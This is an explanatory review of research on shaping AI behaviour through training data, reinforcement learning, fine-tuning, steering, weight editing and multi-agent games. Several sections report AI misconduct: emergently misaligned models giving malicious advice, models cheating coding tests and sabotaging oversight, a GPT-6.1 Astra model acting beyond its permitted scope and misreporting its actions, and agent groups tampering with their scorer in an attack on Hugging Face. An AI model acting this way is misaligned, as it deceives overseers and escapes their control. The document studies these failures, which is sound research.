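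With one number instead of eight, *w* is the slope of a line. Suppose a model has trained only on lines with slopes of 1 and 3, and the prompt contains the points (1, 5) and (2, 10). There are two ways to estimate the slope:

- A model that chooses among the slopes it has seen will pick 3, which fits better than 1.
- Ridge regression, a general method, estimates the slope as Σ*xy*/(Σ*x*² + *σ*²), where *σ*² is the variance of the noise. If *σ*² is 0.25, this gives 25/5.25, or about 4.8, which is close to the true slope of 5.

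The first method gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so the training objective favours it. Models trained on up to about 64 tasks followed this method and did badly on new tasks. Models trained on more tasks moved towards ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for their 8-layer model. Below it, more examples of each task made the model rely more on the tasks it had seen, while above it they made the model better at new tasks. A 4-layer model had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which did not move when the model was trained four times as long. Penalising large weights also lowered the threshold, but the model's predictions got worse.

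A developer watching only the training loss could easily be misled, because models above the threshold did slightly worse on their training tasks than the first method would have. They could solve new tasks because they had not settled on that method. The ability can be designed in this setting, since anyone can choose the number of tasks. But the researchers had to train models on both sides of the threshold to find it, and its position depended on the size of the model and the number of values in *w*.

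### Leaving knowledge out of the training text

A developer who wants a model to lack certain knowledge can leave the text that teaches it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology related to biological weapons, using questions about harmless background knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, so the safeguard had to survive attempts to undo it.

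The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained the control model on all the text. For the strictest filter, they dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. They used a little of the remaining text twice for the filtered models, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

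Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice questions, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | No filter | Strictest filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
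| Weapons-related biology, options shown together | 43.0 | 35.4 | 25 |
| Weapons-related biology, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 25 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 25 |

The filtered model scored at chance on one version but ten points above chance on the other. Some of those ten points may come from general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. The model lost little other knowledge. Its average score across four general tests fell by half a point with this filter and rose by nearly two points with a milder one, so the half-point drop may have little to do with filtering.

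O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts, in this case 305 million tokens from relevant papers. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the main training. One of those safeguards, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic, quickly stopped working even when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores.

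However, a filtered model can still learn from its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it. Someone with a search tool could therefore supply much of the information the filter removed.

Filtering reduced the models' knowledge of this biology, and the team tried to suppress it further by adding documents with false statements about the same subject. These documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The team suspects that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

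*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing whole documents with removing only the relevant tokens. The aim was to remove medical knowledge but keep knowledge of biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of text removed between 3 and 50 per cent. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than removing documents did.

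Both methods became more effective as the models grew. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The models trained without medical tokens also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, although some researchers had worried that a model must know about a subject to learn to refuse questions about it.

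A developer can also actively suppress knowledge during training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered text but regularly added steps of gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss on medical text. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as many tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression did more harm to performance on the text they wanted the model to know, though this trade-off improved as models got larger.

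All these experiments removed facts about a subject. Filtering seems to work less well on a general tendency, such as writing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found them not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than narrower behaviours.

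Some dangerous knowledge is also hard to separate from useful knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of hacking and defending against it, which draw on much the same skills. It leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more thorough filtering, and whether they could develop dangerous abilities from harmless text. Developers have already relied on filtering in biology. The training data of Evo 2, a model of DNA, exclude viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had tested how well such filtering resists tampering in biological models.

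### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding exercises. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way get more problems right, but researchers disagree about whether they gain new abilities or only become more reliable at what they could already do.

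The disagreement depends on a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table gives an invented example with two problems.

| | *p* for problem A | *p* for problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 1.00 |
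| After training | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The trained model is about eight times as likely to be right on its first attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B however often it tries. Yue and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2025. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that standard training often improved pass@1 but did not raise pass@*k* for large *k*, and sometimes lowered it. The paper's explanation is that training has no success to reward when every attempt at a problem fails, so the model learns nothing from the problems it cannot already solve.

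*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that training on simple steps lets a model combine them into solutions it did not produce before. It cites experiments on artificial tasks in which pass@*k* rose substantially.

Both sides could be right, because training can enable a model to solve long problems in practice by making it more reliable at steps it could already do some of the time. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, the chances multiply, and 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the whole problem about 12 per cent of the time.

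For a developer, whether training has some initial success to build on matters more than which description is correct. The search for cellular automata that classify density also depended on partial success, because a genetic algorithm can only breed from rules that do something right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* likewise concludes that the hardest problems need some outside structure before rewards become useful. Similarly, a teacher would usually cover subtraction and short division before long division.

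A reward for correct answers also leaves the reasoning unspecified. Many of these models write out their reasoning before answering, and people would like to check it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer changes when researchers cut its reasoning short, and whether another model can tell from the reasoning which answer it supports. Rewarding correct answers did not ensure that a model did well on either measure. Developers who want reasoning they can check have to train for it, and the paper tests rewards that do so.

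### When narrow training changes everything else

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behavior that goes against what people intend an AI system to do.

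Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they made three sets of answers to 6,000 questions, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set with three random seeds and asked the resulting models 44 questions that might draw out malicious answers. Both kinds of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, and correct advice did not. For example, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

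The correct answers serve as a control, showing that fine-tuning on a narrow subject is not enough to cause the problem. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar comparison in four model families, including two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. Each had one version trained on insecure code and another trained on secure code in the same way. Alignment scores fell in all four families after training on insecure code.

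Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer and has no bad answers to copy. Rewarding wrong advice still made a reasoning model, o3-mini, broadly misaligned, which suggested to them that training had strengthened something already present in the model. They found patterns of internal activity that they interpret as "personas", or kinds of character, and one toxic persona was active in every misaligned model they examined. On this account, training a model to give bad advice makes it more like a character who would give such advice and who also behaves badly in other ways.

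Other results fit the idea that earlier training matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also changed the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the wider misalignment, but found no strong example.

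Some kinds of bad training do not produce the effect. Wang and colleagues trained models on real coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat the tests. The researchers found no broad misalignment, though deception and attempts to sabotage oversight increased.

### A repair that depends on the question

Wang and colleagues reported that, after they fine-tuned a model on insecure code, training it on just 200 examples of good behaviour removed the misalignment they could measure. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a model can pass the usual tests after such corrective training and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles the harmful training data.

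In one experiment, models were trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They were then asked general questions, once in the usual way and once with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over three or more random seeds.

| Model | Usual questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
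|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Even 5 per cent insecure code in the mixture left some misalignment when the researchers asked for the Python format, though a developer who asked only the usual questions would have concluded that the mixture was almost harmless. The misalignment also remained when the researchers trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, fifty times as many examples as in Wang's repair.

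In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. They varied the share of fish recipes. When it was 20 per cent, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The model's accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness was unchanged, so that test did not detect the misalignment.

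Researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting. This prevented misalignment on the usual questions, but similarly worded instructions could bring it back, even when they meant the opposite. Misalignment was less frequent when the model had written its own training answers or when the answers included reasoning, but it still occurred.

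A larger share of insecure code in the training data usually meant more misalignment, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and on others it rose abruptly. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three mixtures to rule out chance. A developer could therefore predict the average rate fairly well and still be wrong about the rate for a particular user's question.

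These experiments are artificial, and few companies would deliberately train a model on poisoned recipes. But Dubiński and colleagues point out that some bad examples may get into real training data by accident, where helpful ones will greatly outnumber them. A model trained on this kind of mixture looks safe on the usual tests.

Broad misalignment was unplanned when Betley and colleagues first observed it. Once they had described it, other teams could deliberately produce it in several models by choosing the training data, so it can now be designed. Training a model to write insecure code while behaving well everywhere else has proved much harder, although it sounds like a smaller change.

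### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. The company had designed the model to carry out long tasks with little human help. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, tests found that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

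The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a difficult task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described it as difficult to balance an agent's need to push through obstacles with its need to stay within its permitted scope.

Training for persistence may have made the model worse at respecting limits, but OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause, and the press reports give no rates for either behaviour. The decision better supports the more modest claim that a leading developer had a requirement for how its model should behave, trained a model that did not meet it, and found this out by testing the finished model.

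### Which targets training hits, and how many runs it takes

Training is most reliable when developers can identify the data a model learns an ability from, or can check its success on problems it already sometimes solves. Medical facts and simple arithmetic each meet at least one of these conditions. Staying within an authorised scope meets neither very well, because models don't learn it from any particular set of documents and what counts as success varies by task.

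Even a reliable method needs several training runs to show that it is reliable. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running their most compute-intensive filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, 0.83 per cent of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. To show that the filter worked, they also had to train a control model without it. They trained four models with different combinations of filters, and all four scored lower than the control on the weapons-related questions. If we count these as four successes of one method, the true success rate could still be as low as 47 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

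Small models take little compute to train, so researchers can train many of them. Raventós and colleagues could train a model for each number of tasks and try several learning rates for each. Fine-tuning also takes much less compute than training from scratch, so the studies of emergent misalignment could use three or six seeds for each condition. A company that trains one very large model has only one result. If that model fails its tests, the company has to repair it, train another or withhold it.

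But more runs would not have revealed the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found, because a developer would have had to ask the models about fishing to see it. They could have trained a hundred models on the recipes, asked each one about road trips and seen nothing wrong.

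## Changing the internal parts of a trained network

A developer whose model fails its tests could also change the network's components rather than the training data. This would be a more direct kind of design, provided someone can tell which components to change.

Researchers can work on a trained network's weights, activations, features or circuits. Weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers that neurons pass on while the model processes a particular text. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to something people recognise, such as text being inside a quotation. *ADAG* (2026) defines a circuit as what remains of a model's computation after researchers discard everything irrelevant to a particular output.

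### Writing the weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language with two kinds of operation. One works on each token separately, as a layer of neurons does. The other selects certain positions in the text for each position and averages a value over them, as attention does.

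Their main example is a program that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The first line marks each token 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if not. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions. The table traces the program for the input x, a, c, x.

| Token | Mark | Marks selected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
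| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

The compiled network has a working memory of 14 numbers for each token. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the average. A layer of neurons acts as a lookup table and writes the mark. An attention layer then scores each selected token 100 and every other token 0. Attention is proportional to e^score, so the selected tokens receive nearly all of it in equal shares, which produces the average.

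Anyone who knows the program can get the answer by counting, without following the neurons. The output is therefore not weakly emergent, just as the shape of the robots' building was not.

This approach has not scaled to whole language models, mainly because someone has to write the program first, and nobody knows how to write one that holds a conversation. RASP also produces definite outputs, while a language model gives a probability for every possible next token. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model. Researchers now use compiled networks mostly to check whether their methods for interpreting networks find the right mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions collections of 121 and 86 programs for this purpose.

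Even a little training can replace the mechanism a programmer wrote. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress a compiled sorting program into a smaller working memory. The smaller network still sorted almost perfectly, but it appeared to represent each token's target position differently from the program.

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) adds compiled parts to existing language models instead of compiling a whole model. The parts sit in extra channels beside the original network and add, subtract and multiply numbers of up to six digits, with a limit on the size of products. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

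| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7 | 73.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 12,800 examples | 42.2 | 61.7 |
| With compiled arithmetic | 96.7 | 99.7 |

Across 4,392 questions on other subjects, the models' average scores changed by less than half a percentage point.

An earlier version for Granite was less successful. It wrote its answers one digit at a time, although Granite normally reads up to three digits as a single token. On 60 word problems, correct solutions fell from 41 to 22. In 18 of the 19 new failures, the compiled part had done the sum correctly but the rest of the model misread the digits or made a mistake after them, so testing the compiled part alone would not have revealed the problem.

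These results come from one independent researcher, working on a task whose algorithm people have known for centuries. They show that someone with an exact algorithm can sometimes install it in a trained model, but this does not help with abilities that nobody knows how to program.

### Training for simple parts

In an ordinary "dense" network, almost every weight is nonzero and each neuron takes part in many unrelated computations, so it is hard to tell what changing one weight will do. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models whose parts are easier to separate. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

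The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it with every other part of the network frozen at its average activation. At the same loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes, which are neurons or channels between layers, joined by 9 weights. It works in two steps:

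1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another responds positively to a double mark and negatively to a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention channel uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which tells the model which mark to write.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and chooses two if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that it does, and that dense models of similar ability make the same mistake. They predicted a failure of the whole model from its components, which the designers of most trained models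 cannot do.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

Researchers have tried to use sparse models to control dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

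*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which was not true in dense models. Training for sparsity therefore makes a network easier to work on, but the circuits still form through training, and the developer does not choose them.

### Adding a direction to the activations

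Steering changes a dense model without anyone having to understand its circuits. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, in work with Anthropic, introduced "persona vectors", which represent traits such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). To find one, researchers instruct a model to show the trait, instruct it to avoid the trait, and record the average activations at one layer in each case. The persona vector, *v*, is the first average minus the second. While the model writes, they replace the activations *h* at that layer with

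*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) when the model flatters and (1, 2) when it does not. Then *v* is (2, −1), and steering with *α* = 0.5 turns activations of (4, 4) into (5, 3.5). A negative *α* pushes the model away from the trait.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried this with 53 traits in two open-weight models, raising *α* from 0 to 2.5. One of the two, gpt-oss-20b, scored both models' answers, including its own, from 0 to 100 on each trait. The researchers called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if it started lower and rose by at least 10.

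| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Steerable | 28 | 18 |
| Natural | 24 | 29 |
| Neither | 1 | 6 |

The last figure includes "evil" because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to find the vector for "evil". The researchers instead took the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model.

Steering had the largest effects on hyperbole, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy. All nine traits that concern carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models and hardly changed. Zeng and colleagues only tried to strengthen traits, so these results do not show whether steering could make a model less persistent.

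Steering one trait can change others. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that a vector for nervousness raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4. When Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once, some pairs of steerable traits weakened each other. A score for tone may also be a poor predictor of what a model will do. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) therefore also records decisions, such as how much money a steered model shares with another player.

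Side effects on safety can be larger than the effect on the trait itself. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that teach a bad trait, adding the trait's vector during training and removing it afterwards. This is meant to reduce how much of the trait is learned by the weights, since the vector already supplies it. The table shows the results for hallucination, and its first two columns of figures give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on one safety test.

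| Model | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

Without steering, the fine-tuned models' trait scores were between 89 and 100. On Llama, the vector therefore did little to reduce hallucination but made the model refuse harmful requests far more often. Scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths, so that test did not reveal the change.

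The change was welcome in this case. Tang and colleagues suggest that much of it may have restored refusal that the fine-tuning seems to have weakened by itself. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent on one safety test, while compliance with unsafe requests fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent on another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

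Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the original models while the models were generating text. This kept every trait score below 6 per cent, usually with little loss of coherence. The exception was hallucination in Llama, where the strongest steering reduced the coherence score to 40 per cent.

### Editing stored facts

Suppose a company appoints a new chief executive and a developer wants a finished model to know. One family of methods treats a layer's weights, *W*, as a memory. When the model reads the company's name, the layer receives a list of activations *k*, the "key", and produces *Wk*, which helps the model recall facts about the company. The developer first finds an output *v*\* that makes the model give the new name, then changes the weights so that *k* produces it. In its simplest form, the change is

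*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*·*k*).

Multiplying both sides by *k* gives *W*′*k* = *v*\*, as intended. For any other key *q*, the output changes by

(*v*\* − *Wk*) × (*k*·*q*) / (*k*·*k*).

An edit for key *k* leaves the output for another key *q* unchanged only if *k*·*q* is zero, meaning that the two keys are orthogonal. If the keys have length 1 and *k*·*q* is 0.02, the output for *q* moves by 2 per cent of the correction, which is probably harmless. But the effects of 2,000 unrelated edits add up like random steps, to about √2,000 × 2 per cent, or 89 per cent of one correction. Practical methods are designed to disturb other keys less, but they have the same problem.

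*Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports that editing medical facts with a method called MEMIT reduced a model's scores on trivia and mathematics tests to zero within 100 edits. AlphaEdit, a newer method that takes earlier edits into account, preserved most general abilities over the same number of edits. However, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) finds that both methods fail by 2,000 edits, when the model loses earlier edits and much of its general language ability.

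The usual tests of editing can miss this damage. They check that the fact has changed, that the model gives the new answer to a rephrased question, and that some unrelated answers have not changed. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) examined five combinations of model and editing method. After 1,000 edits, three of them scored no better than chance on MMLU, although every edit still counted as a success.

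The same paper reports that edited models also became worse at deciding whether to believe a document or their own memory, even about facts that nobody had edited. In the quarter of cases where a model was most confident, its error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent, while its overall error rate rose much less.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, offer an explanation for why repeated edits damage a model's general abilities. A weight matrix responds much more strongly to some input directions than to others, and general abilities are closely tied to the strongest ones. These directions are sensitive to small changes, rather like stiff combinations of parameters, and the edits gradually disrupt them. Protecting them preserved general abilities much better in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

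It may be easier to keep the facts in a separate memory. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes entries in a memory that the model looks up by short sequences of words. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six general tasks, though its score on one of them fell further. The model must be built with such a memory, so its designers have to plan for editing before they train it. Computer engineers do something similar when they separate a program from its data.

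### How much circuit analysis explains

Tracing the circuit behind a behaviour would give developers a better idea of what to change and what else the change would affect, but researchers can currently do this only for some behaviours. Researchers publishing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread report that their method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present in detail are successes.

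This figure counts prompts that the researchers chose, and they judged for themselves which results were satisfying, so it does not mean that they can explain a quarter of what the model does. Nobody has a list of all a model's behaviours from which to calculate a better percentage.

An analysis can also be informative without being complete. Many of these studies produce an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each internal part influenced others as the model produced an answer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls its own explanations incomplete because nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph alone. The circuit for quotation marks meets a higher standard, because its 12 nodes can do the task almost perfectly with the rest of the network frozen.

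Developers can still use a part that they do not fully understand. For example, they can use a persona vector to make a model less sycophantic, although nobody has traced every step by which the model produces flattery. Developers can therefore change some high-level traits through a model's internal parts, as long as someone tests for side effects well beyond the trait.

No one has yet shown how far this extends to complex abilities. Debugging a large program, for example, involves knowing the language, guessing what the programmer wanted and planning how to find the fault. None of these studies tries to install or remove such an ability by changing the network's parts. Gao and colleagues think capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description could capture. If so, a developer who wanted such an ability would still have to train for it and test the result.

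## Groups of AI agents as a further layer

A model that has passed all its tests may later work in a group, where it is only one component. Developers now run groups of AI agents, language models that act on their own using tools such as web browsers and message boards. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) report in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026 and worked together to tamper with the program that scored them. This led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

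Simple games are a good way to test whether a developer who chooses every agent's model and instructions also determines how the group will behave, because researchers can follow every move.

### A naming game for language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a language model play a game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name, usually a letter, from the same list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt gives each agent the rules and the results of its last five games. It does not mention a group, so the agent's only incentive is to match its current partner, whether or not the whole group agrees.

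The researchers tested four models with a list of ten letters. Groups of each model settled on a single letter, and all but the oldest model, Llama 2, did so at about the same speed. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement.

Ashery and colleagues call these conventions spontaneous. They chose a game that leads to agreement in earlier mathematical models, so agreement was to be expected. But nobody specified which letter it should be on, and the groups settled on some letters more often than others.

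### How a group acquires a favourite letter

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M. With no previous games to refer to, they chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference.

If agent A plays Q and its partner, agent B, plays M, both lose 50 points. An agent that has just failed usually copies its last partner, so in the next game A plays M with a probability of 95.1 per cent and B plays Q with one of 99.5 per cent. If both switch, but A meets an agent playing Q and B meets one playing M, both fail again.

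A and B have now had the same experiences with the letters swapped. In the third game, A returns to Q 45.1 per cent of the time and B returns to M 84.8 per cent of the time. If the letters were interchangeable, these rates would be equal. The table gives the percentage of agents that choose their first letter again in that game.

| First two games | First letter was Q | First letter was M |
|---|---|---|
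| Failed, switched, failed | 45.1 | 84.8 |
| Failed, switched, succeeded | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Succeeded, repeated, failed | 6.4 | 15.9 |
| Succeeded twice | 98.9 | 99.9 |

If all eight histories are equally common, 56.3 per cent of choices in the third game are M. Almost four-fifths of this imbalance comes from agents that have failed twice. Because M is then more common, agents that play it succeed more often and keep playing it. All 40 groups settled on M.

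Testing agents individually before their first game would not have revealed this, and testing them after one game would have been slightly misleading, because they chose M only 48.7 per cent of the time at that point.

### Overturning a convention

The researchers also took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added "committed" agents that always played the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that changed the whole group's choice.

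| Model | Groups that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The necessary share ranged from zero to two-thirds, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on Q switched to M by themselves.

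Ashery and colleagues say that all four models developed a collective bias, but the evidence for Claude is weak. Claude's split was 26 to 14, and a fair coin would give one at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. Both letters were also equally easy to overturn.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that nobody can distinguish these results from models repeating what they learned about such games in training. The naming-game team answers in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the strength and direction of the bias vary between models, which is hard to explain by training data alone. In the original experiments, groups also developed favourites when the names were random strings and when the researchers reworded the instructions. For a designer, it matters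 little where an agent's habits came from, because they still produced a group preference that the agents did not show at the start.

### Testing an agent with every possible memory

A more thorough test of a single agent would cover every memory it could have. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did this for four models. With two names, each game has four possible results, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible memories of five games. For each memory, the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each name. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups without running the model again, and the results closely matched those from groups of real models.

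They used eleven pairs of words associated with stereotypes. Some groups exaggerated the agents' initial preference, some reversed it, and some developed a preference the agents had lacked. For example, a Llama agent on its own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of agents running on two of the models favoured "her", while groups running on either of the other two favoured "his".

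Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. For very large groups, Flint and colleagues use an equation that ignores individual agents and follows only *x*ₖ, the share of agents with memory *k*:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

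Here *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* will have memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The first term counts agents whose memory changes from *k* to something else, and the second counts agents who acquire memory *k*.

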